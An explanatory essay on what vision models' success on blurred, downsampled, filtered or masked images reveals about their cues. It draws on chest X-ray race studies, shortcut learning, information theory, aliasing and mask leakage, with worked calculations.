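# What a vision model's success on heavily degraded images shows about the cues it uses

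## What a degradation test is and why its results are disputed

A degradation test removes information from images in a controlled way and measures how well a model still performs on them. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. The predictions stayed better than chance even when the team shrank the X-rays to 4 by 4 pixels. This is puzzling because 16 grey pixels are too few to show a ribcage or anything else a radiologist could name.

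Researchers run degradation tests on classifiers of ordinary photographs, on models that analyze medical scans, and on vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. The tests are meant to show which cues a model's success depends on, but success on an unreadable image fits several explanations.

The sixteen squares may still carry a signal, a pattern that predicts the label (the recorded answer for each image) because of the thing the label names, as a tumour's outline predicts cancer. For race, this might be an average difference between bodies that remains as coarse light and dark. Or the squares may carry an artefact, a pattern that predicts the label because of how people took, collected or processed the images. For example, if one clinic's machine makes slightly darker pictures and that clinic treats more Black patients, darkness predicts race even without any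 difference in anatomy.

A model's success could also be due to luck or faulty measurement. It may score well by chance on a small test set, or because of leakage, where scans of the same patient appear in both the training and test images. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, reused two of the X-ray samples from the race study, split in the same way. They report that no patient's scans appear in more than one subset, and each test set holds tens of thousands of scans. Luck and leakage therefore look like weak explanations of the race result, so the remaining candidates are signal and artefact.

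### Coarse and fine structure

From across a wide street, a finely striped shirt looks plain grey, but the broad shape of the person wearing it stays clear. The stripes and the shape differ in spatial frequency, which is how often light and dark alternate across a picture. The stripes alternate many times across the view, which is a high frequency, and the body only a few times, which is a low one.

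In *Hybrid images*, Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006) added the fine structure of a stern woman's face to the coarse structure of an angry man's, producing a single picture that looks like the woman up close and like the man from a few metres away. They separated the two kinds of structure with a low-pass filter, which keeps coarse structure and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter, which does the reverse. The hybrid is H = I₁·G₁ + I₂·(1 − G₂), where I₁ and I₂ are the two pictures, broken down into their frequencies, and each G multiplies every frequency by a gain that is near 1 for coarse structure and falls towards 0 for fine. They define the cut-off as the frequency where the gain has dropped to one half, so the filter removes detail gradually and some structure just past the cut-off survives. They measure frequency in cycles per image, which does not depend on how many pixels the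 picture has.

Filtering is one of several operations that turn up in degradation tests:

| Operation | What the experimenter does | What it should remove |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbourhood; a common form of low-pass filtering | Texture and sharp edges |
| Low-pass filtering | Keeps frequencies below a cut-off and damps those above it | Everything finer than a chosen scale |
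| High-pass filtering | Keeps frequencies above a cut-off and damps those below it | Overall brightness, shading and large shapes |
| Downsampling | Reduces the image to fewer pixels, usually by averaging neighbouring ones | Detail smaller than a new pixel |
| Pixellation | Replaces each block of pixels by one uniform value and keeps the image's size | Detail smaller than a block |
| Added noise | Adds a random amount to the value of each pixel | Faint patterns, which the random variation swamps |
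| Masking | Covers or blanks out a region | Whatever that region showed |

The last column gives only the intended effect of each operation, since an operation can leave some of its target behind and can add patterns of its own. Degradation still narrows down the cues a model could be using. If plain averaging shrinks a 320 by 320 X-ray to 4 by 4, each remaining pixel is the average of 6,400 original ones. A row of four pixels can carry at most two cycles of light and dark, so any cue that predicts race at that size must be very coarse.

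### Training, testing and chance

An image classifier is a neural network made of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The final layer gives a score for every possible label. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly running labelled images through the network, measuring how far the scores are from the correct labels, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error. The procedure doesn't specify which patterns in the images the network should use, so the network can come to rely on any pattern that reduces the error.

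Researchers usually split their images at random into a training set and a test set, and judge the network on the test set. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) also degraded the test images. They took four networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and tested them on 10,000 other photographs with increasing amounts of blur, noise, compression and contrast loss. Even moderate blur cut accuracy sharply. Under heavy noise, average accuracy fell below 20 per cent, although people could still recognise the pictures easily.

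The two studies used different designs, which can explain why this result looks like the opposite of the X-ray puzzle. Dodge and Karam used test-time degradation, in which a model trained on intact images is tested on degraded ones. Gichoya and colleagues trained models on filtered X-rays. This is retraining on degraded images, in which a new model is trained and tested on images degraded in the same way. A network trained only on clean photographs hasn't learned to use the information that remains in a blurred one, so it can fail where a retrained network succeeds.

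Any score must be compared with chance, the score that guessing would earn. With 1,000 equally common categories, a guess is right 0.1 per cent of the time, so a network whose accuracy falls to 15 per cent has lost most of its ability but is still far above chance. Accuracy can be misleading when two groups differ in size. In one of the samples that Glocker and colleagues used, 78 per cent of the scans come from patients who identify as White, so a program that answers "White" every time scores 78 per cent without using the images.

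Medical studies often report AUC instead, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of diagnostic statistics, describes it as the chance that a randomly drawn positive case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. For example, three patients with a disease and four without form twelve positive-negative pairs, and a model that puts nine of them in the right order has an AUC of 9/12, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The program that always answers "White" gets 0.5 because it gives everyone the same score. *Calibrating multiplex serology for Helicobacter pylori*, a paper on blood tests, includes a warning that AUC can mislead when one group is far larger than the other. On a big test set, an AUC of 0.55 can be solid evidence that the input contains some relevant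 information, even if the model is of no use for diagnosing anybody.

### Shortcuts

A random split puts any quirk of the collection in both the training and test data, so a network that depends on the quirk still passes. This weakness matters a great deal for degradation tests. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many failures of this kind under the term "shortcut learning". A shortcut is a cue that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change.

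Their toy example is a network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. At least three cues separate these images perfectly: shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), and position. The network learned to use position, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere. People would have used shape, but nothing in the training images favored shape over position.

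Geirhos and colleagues also give a real example, a pneumonia model that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but surprisingly badly on X-rays from others. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff place in the corner of the picture, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals see more cases than others. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists other terms for such cues, including "spurious correlations", "Clever Hans behavior" and "confounders".

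Shortcuts and artefacts overlap, and the token is both. But an artefact that many hospitals share will keep working at a new hospital, so a test there will not expose it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, ran into this problem with models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and they warn that testing on outside data may not be enough to catch a badly behaved model.

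### Presence, use and validity

Much of the dispute over degradation tests comes from confusing three claims: that the image contains the information (presence), that the model relies on it (use), and that it is a signal rather than an artefact (validity).

The presence of a cue is usually the easiest thing to show. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran about 230,000 chest X-rays through six pretrained networks and kept the features, which are the numbers each network computes for an image. A simple linear classifier trained on those features could tell male from female patients with an AUC of 0.942, which shows that chest X-rays contain information about a patient's sex.

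Testing whether a model uses a characteristic requires a different experiment. Kim and colleagues subtracted from the features the part that a patient's sex predicts linearly, then retrained simple classifiers for ten chest findings, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. The average AUC fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to decode from the features than sex, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the average AUC by 0.018, the largest drop among the 24 patient characteristics they tried. So how easily someone can decode a characteristic is a poor guide to how much a diagnosis depends on it. However, a more flexible classifier could still recover sex from the cleaned features with an AUC of 0.97, so the near-zero drop rules out only linear reliance on sex.

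A network's features can contain information that its output doesn't use. Glocker and colleagues explain this with two tasks that share the same features but weight them differently. Suppose a network computes two unrelated numbers with equal variance for each scan, x₁ and x₂. The disease score is x₁ + x₂, and race corresponds to x₁ − x₂. A new classifier trained on the two numbers can recover race, but the disease score is uncorrelated with race.

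A study of knee X-rays illustrates the problem of validity. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from the X-rays whether people abstained from beer or from refried beans. The networks did so with surprising accuracy. They must have used information in the images, since they had nothing else to go on, but nobody thinks that eating beans visibly changes a knee. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, an account from Dartmouth Health, the hospital system where the team works, points to differences in X-ray equipment and to clinical site markers. Removing such cues helped only a little, because the networks then picked up others.

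Masking can show that a model uses a cue and also raise doubts about whether that cue is valid. *Mask of Truth* masked different parts of medical images and found strong evidence that chest X-ray models depend on regions that should not matter. The AUC showed no such dependence for the eye disease glaucoma, and the study warns that a model may attend to the correct region and still use the wrong feature within it.

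### When a cue counts as an artefact

Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by putting a drain into the chest, so many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" also show a tube. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on software for detecting shortcuts, lists this among the documented cases in which a model can detect the drain instead of the disease. Such a model doesn't help a patient who has not had a drain put in yet. But one of the ten findings that Kim and colleagues worked with is "Support Devices", a label for tubes and lines, and for that label the same drain in the same X-ray is what a model should detect.

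No agreed definition settles such cases in advance. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (May 2026) still describes the field as lacking a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers to find what researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. Some papers used the word in more than one sense. It meant that the correlation would not hold on new data in 44 per cent of the papers, that it was irrelevant to the task in 36 per cent, that it could do harm in 28 per cent, and that a person would not use it in 18 per cent. Only 12 of the 287 used the textbook criterion, that the correlation is not causal.

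The textbook criterion would not solve the problem anyway. Bell and Wang point out that the range of the tide varies with the brightness of the night because both depend on the moon. Neither causes the other, but a model that predicts tides from moonlight might work fairly well as long as the correlation holds. Whether that is good enough depends on what the model is for.

Whether the signal in the sixteen grey squares is an artefact also depends on the question being asked. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social, political and legal construct and use patients' own reports as the labels, so it is unclear what a signal for race in an X-ray would be. Someone who asks whether bodies differ between the groups should count a difference in machine settings between clinics as an artefact. But a hospital worried that a diagnostic model treats patients differently by race has no reason to discount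 that difference, because a model can pick up machine settings as readily as anatomy.

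## What success on degraded images can and cannot prove

Presence, use and validity need different evidence, and a degradation test provides the strongest evidence about presence. If a model retrained on degraded images beats chance on sound test data, some information about the label must have survived the degradation. This follows from a theorem and holds even when a person can't make out anything in the images.

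### Why degradation cannot add information about the label

Call the label Y, the intact image X and the degraded image Z. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the label, averaged over many images. It is zero if image and label are independent and positive otherwise. For a label with two equally common values it can be at most 1 bit. The data-processing inequality compares the two versions of the image:

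I(X;Y) ≥ I(Z;Y)

It holds whenever the experimenter makes Z from X without any other access to the label, as in ordinary blurring, filtering or shrinking. The proof is short. The information that X and Z jointly carry about Y splits in two ways:

I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z)

Here I(Z;Y|X) is the information about the label that the degraded image adds when the intact image is already known. This term is zero because the degraded image is made from X. I(X;Y|Z) can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

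A model computes its answer A from the degraded image, so the same argument gives I(Z;Y) ≥ I(A;Y). Suppose a retrained model is right 60 per cent of the time on two equally common classes. A coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time has an uncertainty of 0.971 bits, so the answers carry at least 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits about the label. Both the degraded images and the intact ones must therefore carry at least 0.029 bits about the label.

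Sound test data requires ruling out luck and leakage, and also degrading every class in the same way. If a technician shrinks the cancer scans with one program and the healthy scans with another, the small images can differ by class even if the originals did not.

A score at chance proves much less, because the image may still contain information that the model failed to extract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for inspecting neural networks, describes the same asymmetry for simple classifiers trained on a network's internal values. High accuracy indicates that the information is present, but low accuracy can mean either that it is absent or that the classifier is too simple to extract it.

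### Usable information

Mutual information describes what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted encrypted message. The message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans because enough computation would decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone without that computing power.

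They therefore define information relative to a class of models, V:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty that any model in V can reach when given the image X, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty without the image. If V contains every possible function, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. If V is narrower, processing the image can raise this difference, as decrypting a message does for a human reader. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the processing creates no information and only makes existing information easier to use.

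Throwing away part of an image can have the same effect. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) first prove a version of the inequality for error rates: the best possible classifier of processed images never makes fewer errors than the best possible classifier of the originals. They then study a classifier that learns to separate two classes of random points in d dimensions. It estimates the centre of each class from N training points and assigns each new point to the nearer centre. They show that reducing the number of dimensions while keeping the distance between the centres lowers the approximate error for every finite N.

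The gain can be considerable. For classes whose centres lie two standard deviations apart, with 1,000 training points each, Turgeman and Tirer's formula gives an error of 24.0 per cent in 2,000 dimensions and 20.7 per cent in 1,000. A classifier given the true centres would have an error of 15.9 per cent in either case. The learned classifier does better in fewer dimensions because it has fewer numbers to estimate, and so less noise in its estimates. The gain is guaranteed only if the difference between the classes stays intact, so the guarantee doesn't cover a blur that removes part of that difference.

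How much processing helps also depends on the model. In *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) simulated poor brain scans by keeping only the low frequencies of sharp ones and adding noise. They trained one network to restore the scans and others to detect a small artificial lesion. In one setting, small detection networks did better on the restored scans, while larger ones did better on the unrestored scans. The restoration had evidently removed something that only the larger networks could use. But in a harder task with three classes, networks of every size did better on the restored scans, though the advantage shrank as the networks grew. In *Impact of deep learning-based image super-resolution on binary signal detection*, Zhang, Kelkar and colleagues (2021) found that sharpening simulated medical images with neural networks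 often improved detection little or not at all and sometimes harmed it, but could help weaker detectors under certain conditions.

Blurring adds no information to a scan, even when a model scores better on blurred scans than on sharp ones. A curve of AUC against resolution shows only what one kind of network could extract from one training set. The images may retain more information than the curve suggests, and that information may decline differently as resolution falls.

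### A difference of one grey level

A small calculation shows how a model can succeed on an image with no visible content. The example uses two classes of grey images, each 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. The classes differ only in that images in class A are on average 1 grey level brighter than images in class B. Within each class, overall brightness varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 2. Each pixel also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 20.

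Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive the AUC of a single measurement that follows a normal distribution in both groups:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Here d is the difference between the class means divided by the standard deviation within a class, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If one image is drawn at random from each class, the AUC is the chance that the class A measurement minus the class B measurement is above zero. That difference has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance 2σ², which gives the formula. The formula also works well on real data. When Austin and Steyerberg used age alone to predict death within 30 days among 9,298 heart attack patients, they observed an AUC of 0.759, and the formula gave 0.760.

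For one pixel of the intact image, the two sources of variation give a total variance of 2² + 20² = 404, or a standard deviation of 20.1. So d = 1/20.1 = 0.050, d/√2 = 0.035, and the AUC is Φ(0.035) = 0.514, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Averaging all 224² = 50,176 pixels of the image divides the noise by the square root of the pixel count, from 20 to 20/224 = 0.089. The variation in overall brightness doesn't shrink, because it affects all the pixels of an image together. The standard deviation of the average is therefore √(2² + 0.089²) = 2.002, which gives d = 0.4995, d/√2 = 0.353 and an AUC of 0.638.

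| What the classifier reads | Pixels averaged | Standard deviation | d | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One original pixel | 1 | 20.10 | 0.050 | 0.514 |
| The average of a 10 by 10 patch | 100 | 2.83 | 0.354 | 0.599 |
| One pixel after reduction to 4 by 4 | 3,136 | 2.03 | 0.492 | 0.636 |
| The average of the whole image | 50,176 | 2.00 | 0.4995 | 0.638 |
| The image reduced to a single pixel | 50,176 | 2.00 | 0.4995 | 0.638 |

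The last two rows agree because shrinking an image to one pixel by averaging is the same calculation as taking its mean. Shrinking loses no information about the class, since the classes differed only in brightness. For a classifier that can use only one pixel, shrinking the image raises the AUC from 0.51 to 0.64, so the degradation made more of the image's existing information usable to that classifier.

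A person would struggle to see a gap of one grey level under noise twenty times as large. The gap is also a non-robust feature, because making each class A image two levels darker would reverse it without anyone noticing.

The calculation would give the same numbers in the table whatever caused the gap. The subjects in class A might have slightly different tissue, which would make the gap a signal, or the clinic that photographed most of them might use a different exposure setting, which would make it an artefact. A larger test set or a better network would measure the AUC more precisely but would not reveal the cause. To find the cause, someone has to investigate how the images were made, for instance by photographing the same subjects at both exposure settings.

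### Retraining and test-time degradation

The argument so far has been about models retrained on degraded images. Researchers can also test the original model on degraded images without retraining it. Accuracy can be above chance or at chance in either experiment, and the four outcomes support different conclusions.

| Design and result | Presence | Use by the original model | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
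| Retraining, above chance | Label information survives, and the intact images contained it | Not tested, because a new model produced the score | No evidence |
| Retraining, at chance | Either nothing survives, or this kind of model could not extract it from this much data | If nothing survives, any success on intact images depends on something that the degradation removed | No evidence |
| Test-time degradation, above chance | Label information survives, and the intact images contained it | The original model responds to a surviving cue, but may not need that cue on intact images | No evidence |
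| Test-time degradation, at chance | No conclusion, because the information may survive unread | What survives is not enough for this model, or the degraded images are too unlike its training images | No evidence |

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ran both designs on the same degraded pictures. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. In each picture they kept a random 5 per cent of the pixels, about 51 out of 1,024, and set the others to zero. A network trained on intact pictures got 92.5 per cent of intact pictures right but only 10.0 per cent of the sparse ones, the same as guessing. When they trained the same type of network on the sparse pictures, it got 50.3 per cent of them right. Two other types of network showed almost the same contrast.

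The 51 scattered pixels therefore contained information about the category, but the network trained on intact pictures could not use it. Someone who had run only the test-time experiment might have concluded that the pixels contain no such information, while the retraining experiment alone might have led them to think that ordinary networks can recognise objects from so few pixels.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) offer a general way to describe the difference in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Their paper, which is about language models, separates evidence of association from evidence of intervention, which comes from changing a network's internal values and checking whether its behaviour changes.

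Under this scheme, retraining on degraded images shows an association between those images and their labels. Degrading images at test time intervenes on the original model's input, so it supports a claim about how that change affects this model on these images. It doesn't by itself identify which cue causes the effect, because a blur changes many things at once and also makes the image unfamiliar.

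A network can contain information that it doesn't use. In experiments with language networks, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that a classifier could recover a property from a network's internal values with accuracy well above chance, even when that property was random noise with respect to the network's task.

### Sufficient cues and necessary cues

A cue is sufficient for a model if the model can reach the right answer from that cue alone, and necessary if the model fails without it. Success under test-time degradation shows that the information that survived is sufficient for that model, at least on the images it got right. It does not show whether the model needs that information when the whole image is available.

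*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments on the internal parts of language models, stresses that neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. In its worked example, restoring one neuron's output brings back the model's correct behaviour, but damaging any one of three parts removes it. An experimenter who only restored parts would therefore find one that matters, while one who only damaged them would find three.

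Degradation tests are especially hard to interpret when a model has two cues that point to the same answer. Suppose a cancer model adds two scores. A tumour-shaped outline scores +2 and its absence −2. The grey tone typical of the cancer ward's scanner scores +3 and any other tone −3. The model answers "cancer" if the total is above zero. At the hospital where it was trained, patients with cancer go through the ward's scanner and healthy ones do not, so the total is +5 for patients with cancer and −5 for healthy ones.

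Removing the scanner's tone leaves the outline's scores of +2 and −2, and removing the outline leaves the tone's scores of +3 and −3. The model gets every answer right in both tests, so each cue looks dispensable when the other is available. But at a hospital where everybody goes through the type of scanner whose tone adds +3, a healthy patient scores −2 + 3 = +1. The model then classifies every healthy patient as having cancer, a failure that the test without the tone did not reveal.

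*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) works out the same effect mathematically for parts inside a network. If several parts each carry enough to flip the answer, inserting any one of them flips it, regardless of what the others carry. But if an experimenter only removes parts, one of them may appear to do nothing.

Redundancy of this kind is easy to find in real pictures. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, trained networks to tell which of three large internet image collections a picture came from. Guessing would be right 33.3 per cent of the time, and a network trained on the intact pictures reached 82.0 per cent. They then replaced the pictures with drawings of particular kinds of content and trained new networks on those. Labelled boxes around the objects gave 61.5 per cent, and object outlines gave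 73.1 per cent. Adding the boxes to the outlines left accuracy at 73.1 per cent, even though the boxes alone gave far better results than guessing.

The results for frequencies are similar. When sharp filters split each picture at the same cut-off, networks retrained on only the coarse part reached 70.4 per cent accuracy, and networks retrained on only the fine part reached 79.2 per cent. These scores are 11.6 and 2.8 points below accuracy on intact pictures. Together, the losses are less than a third of the 48.7 points by which accuracy on intact pictures exceeded guessing. Both groups of retrained networks scored far above guessing with no frequencies in common, so neither result can show which part the original network mainly used.

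Networks trained on the same pictures can also learn to use different cues. Carter and colleagues searched each CIFAR-10 picture for the 5 per cent of pixels that best preserved one network's confidence in its answer. When shown only those pixels, that network still classified the pictures with 94.8 per cent accuracy. Another network of the same design, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached only 25.8 per cent on the same pixels. But when Carter and colleagues trained new networks on pixels chosen with a network of a different design, the new networks performed well.

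A retrained network can therefore succeed by using a cue that an ordinary network hardly responds to. The same limit applies to remove-and-retrain studies, which delete the pixels that an explanation method ranks as important and train a new model on the rest. In Carter and colleagues' experiment, the search also used the whole picture to choose which pixels to keep, so the positions of those pixels may themselves reveal the category. The high scores therefore don't prove that the pixels' colours were enough to identify it.

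### "It works at 4 by 4, so it must be an artefact"

The inference relies on a difference in what survives at 4 by 4 pixels. Doctors diagnose from shapes and textures, which are lost at that size. Scanners and processing software often change the brightness of a whole picture, and that change remains. By this reasoning, a model that succeeds at 4 by 4 must be using brightness differences introduced by the scanner or software.

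The argument is weak because it assumes that signals always depend on fine detail. A large collection of fluid around one lung can turn much of that side of a chest X-ray white, and a 4 by 4 image is enough to show that one side is brighter than the other. In the brightness example, a difference caused by tissue survives reduction to 4 by 4 exactly as well as one caused by exposure. People's inability to name anything in the small image doesn't show whether the signal has been lost, since they can't see the one-grey-level difference in the large image either.

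Artefacts can also lie in fine detail. A picture's origin depends on how somebody collected it, and Zeng and colleagues' networks recognised that origin better from fine detail than from coarse structure. So we cannot tell from a cue's scale whether it is a signal or an artefact.

Success at 4 by 4 can still count against a specific explanation. A result favours one explanation over another to the extent that it was more likely under that explanation. If a company says its model works by detecting hairline fractures, an equally high score at 4 by 4 is hard to reconcile with that claim, because a crack a few pixels wide hardly changes the average of thousands of pixels. Some coarse cue must allow the same score. That cue might be the scanner, but it might also be swelling around the fracture or the typical age of the patients. If the company retrained its model at 4 by 4, though, the original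 model may still be detecting fractures and not using the coarse cue.

### "It survives every filter, so it must be real"

The opposite inference is that a cue which survives blurring, high-pass filtering and cropping in turn suggests a real property of the subject, because it seems to be present throughout the image. This assumes that an artefact is confined to one region or one level of detail, as a text marker is to a corner and a compression pattern is to fine detail.

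Zeng and colleagues' experiments are a counterexample. Their networks could still tell which of three collections a picture came from after either frequency filter. They could also do so from a sketch of the picture's edges (71.0 per cent accuracy), a map of estimated distances (73.1 per cent), or a random shuffling of all its pixels (52.2 per cent). Even with only the picture's average colour, accuracy was 48.5 per cent, against 33.3 for guessing. The average-colour network recognised mainly one collection, which is darker than the other two.

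Memorising the training pictures can't explain these results. As a check, the team drew three sets of pictures at random from a single collection, converted them to edge sketches or object boxes, and trained networks to tell the sets apart. With few enough pictures, the networks reached 100 per cent on the training data, but they scored 33 per cent on new pictures, which is what guessing would give.

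Chest X-rays have the same property, even after considerable effort to make them alike. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 frontal X-rays from each of four public collections, three American and one Spanish. They gave all the files the same size and compression, kept each patient's images on one side of the split, and rescaled every image to a common mean and spread of brightness. The rescaling would erase the gap in the brightness example. They also cropped the images to the lungs and covered the top corners, where markers usually appear.

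A network still identified the collection with an average F1 score of 99.3 per cent. F1 combines the share of a collection's images that the network finds with the share of its guesses that are right, and random guessing among four equal collections would score about 25 per cent. Dack and Dai then replaced the X-rays with outlines of 14 body structures, drawn by software as thin white lines, and the score was still 88.6 per cent.

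It is unclear what the networks recognised in those outlines. The patients may differ between collections in age or build, and Dack and Dai suggest hidden demographic differences as a possible reason. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained a classifier on the same four collections. For the intact images, it considers the likely source to be differences in scanners, imaging protocols, later processing and text markers.

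When the label is the collection, these traces are what the model is supposed to find. They become artefacts when the label is something else that the collection predicts, as the hospital predicted pneumonia for the model that Geirhos and colleagues describe. If researchers pooled these four collections and one had far more pneumonia than the others, a model could still use the collection as a shortcut after cropping and brightness correction, and to a large extent even when only the outlines were left.

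Each network was retrained on filtered images, so it learned from whatever its filter left. One was trained only on average colours and another only on edge sketches, so those two can't have relied on the same cue. The networks' successes may therefore come from different cues, some of them signals and some artefacts. The word "survives" is misleading because it suggests that a single cue persists through all the filters.

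## What degradation leaves behind and what it adds

The pixel values a network receives from a blurred or shrunken image depend not only on the intended degradation but also on the resizing program, the fill colour and the file format. An experimenter who degrades images to rule out an artefact therefore needs to know whether the operation removes that artefact and whether it adds a new pattern.

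### Block edges

A row of eight pixels that brightens evenly (10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80) becomes 25, 25, 25, 25, 65, 65, 65, 65 when pixellated in blocks of four. Neighbouring pixels, which all differed by 10, are now equal except in the middle, where the value jumps by 40. Pixellation has removed the detail inside each block and added a sharp edge between them.

Such edges make pixellated faces hard for people to recognise. In *Masking in Visual Recognition* (1973), Harmon and Julesz discuss why blurring block portraits makes them easier to recognise, although blurring can only remove information. The simple explanation is that the blur removes the edges, which are high-frequency noise. Their experiments pointed to a more specific explanation, because noise suppressed recognition much more when its frequencies were right next to those of the picture. This may not be the whole explanation,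 because later experimenters also improved recognition by adding more high-frequency noise to the blocks.

The best-known block portrait shows Abraham Lincoln. Salvador Dalí painted a version of it in 1976. According to *Face in blocks*, an online demonstration of the effect, even a viewer 30 metres away needs a little extra blur to recognise Lincoln.

If each block in a pixellated picture is a plain average of the pixels it replaces, the picture contains the same information as a downsampled one, because either can be computed from the other. A network retrained on pixellated pictures therefore has no more information available than one retrained on downsampled pictures. When pictures are degraded only at test time, a network can score differently on the two versions, because only the pixellated one contains a grid of edges that was absent from the training pictures.

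### Aliasing

The simplest way to shrink an image is to keep only every eighth pixel, say. Suppose an X-ray detector produces faint stripes that repeat every nine pixels. Each pixel kept then falls one step earlier in the stripe's cycle than the one before, so the small image shows stripes at full contrast that repeat every nine small pixels, or 72 original ones. This effect, called aliasing, turns fine structure into false coarse structure. A network could therefore use the detector's stripes to succeed on a test meant to leave only large shapes.

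Averaging each run of eight pixels before shrinking the picture reduces the false stripes to an eighth of their contrast. The stripes' ups and downs cancel over nine pixels, so the values at any eight of those pixels add up to minus the ninth. Smoother filters reduce the contrast further, provided they get wider as the picture gets smaller.

Common software does not always widen it. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the imaging library PIL did, while OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch used a fixed width by default. They shrank the same face photographs from 1,024 to 299 pixels across with different programs and compared the results using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure for judging computer-generated pictures. It runs two sets of pictures through a network and compares the means μ and covariances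 Σ of the resulting features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Identical sets score 0. Parmar and colleagues used PIL's bicubic filter as the reference:

| What they compared with the reference photographs | FID |
|---|---|
| Same photographs, PIL's bilinear filter | 0.64 |
| Same photographs, TensorFlow's bilinear filter | 4.34 |
| Same photographs, PyTorch's bilinear filter | 4.36 |
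| Same photographs, keeping single pixels without a filter | 7.43 |
| Artificial faces from the generator StyleGAN2, reference filter | 2.98 |

By this measure, careless shrinking changed real photographs more than replacing them with artificial faces did. They note that, in the worst case, an attacker can hide a completely different picture inside a large one so that it appears only when the large one is shrunk.

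File formats can have a similar effect. When Parmar and colleagues saved 256-pixel faces as JPEG files at quality 75, PIL's default, the FID against the uncompressed versions was about 21, although the pictures looked the same to people. Researchers who blur or shrink images to remove compression traces add new ones if they then save the images as JPEGs.

The resizing method can also change the score. In the earlier example of two classes one grey level apart, a classifier that averages the sixteen pixels of a 4 by 4 image has an AUC of 0.638 if each pixel is the average of 3,136 original ones. If the program instead keeps sixteen of the original pixels unaveraged, much more noise remains and the AUC falls to 0.552. A paper could describe both versions as "4 by 4 images".

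### Masks that give away the class

Masking part of an image can reveal the answer through the shape or position of the masked area. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a network that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. If the experimenter covers the object, the position of the covered patch still gives the answer, so a retrained network can score highly without seeing any of the object's pixels.

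They then measured the leak on CIFAR-10. They chose which pixels to remove using attribution methods, which score each pixel by its importance to a network's answer. They then trained a new network on the masks alone, which show which pixels were removed or kept but contain no picture content. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full pictures and 10 per cent for guessing.

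Their analysis splits the information in a masked picture x′ about the class C into three terms, where M is the mask:

I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′)

The first term is the information the remaining pixel values give about the class once the mask is known, which the experimenter wants to measure. The second is the information the mask gives by itself. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who already has the masked picture. If every removed pixel gets the same recognisable fill colour, anyone can work out the mask from the picture, so the third term is zero and all the information the mask gives about the class counts towards the score.

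That information comes from the full picture, which the attribution method used to choose the mask. The score wrongly counts it as coming from the remaining pixels.

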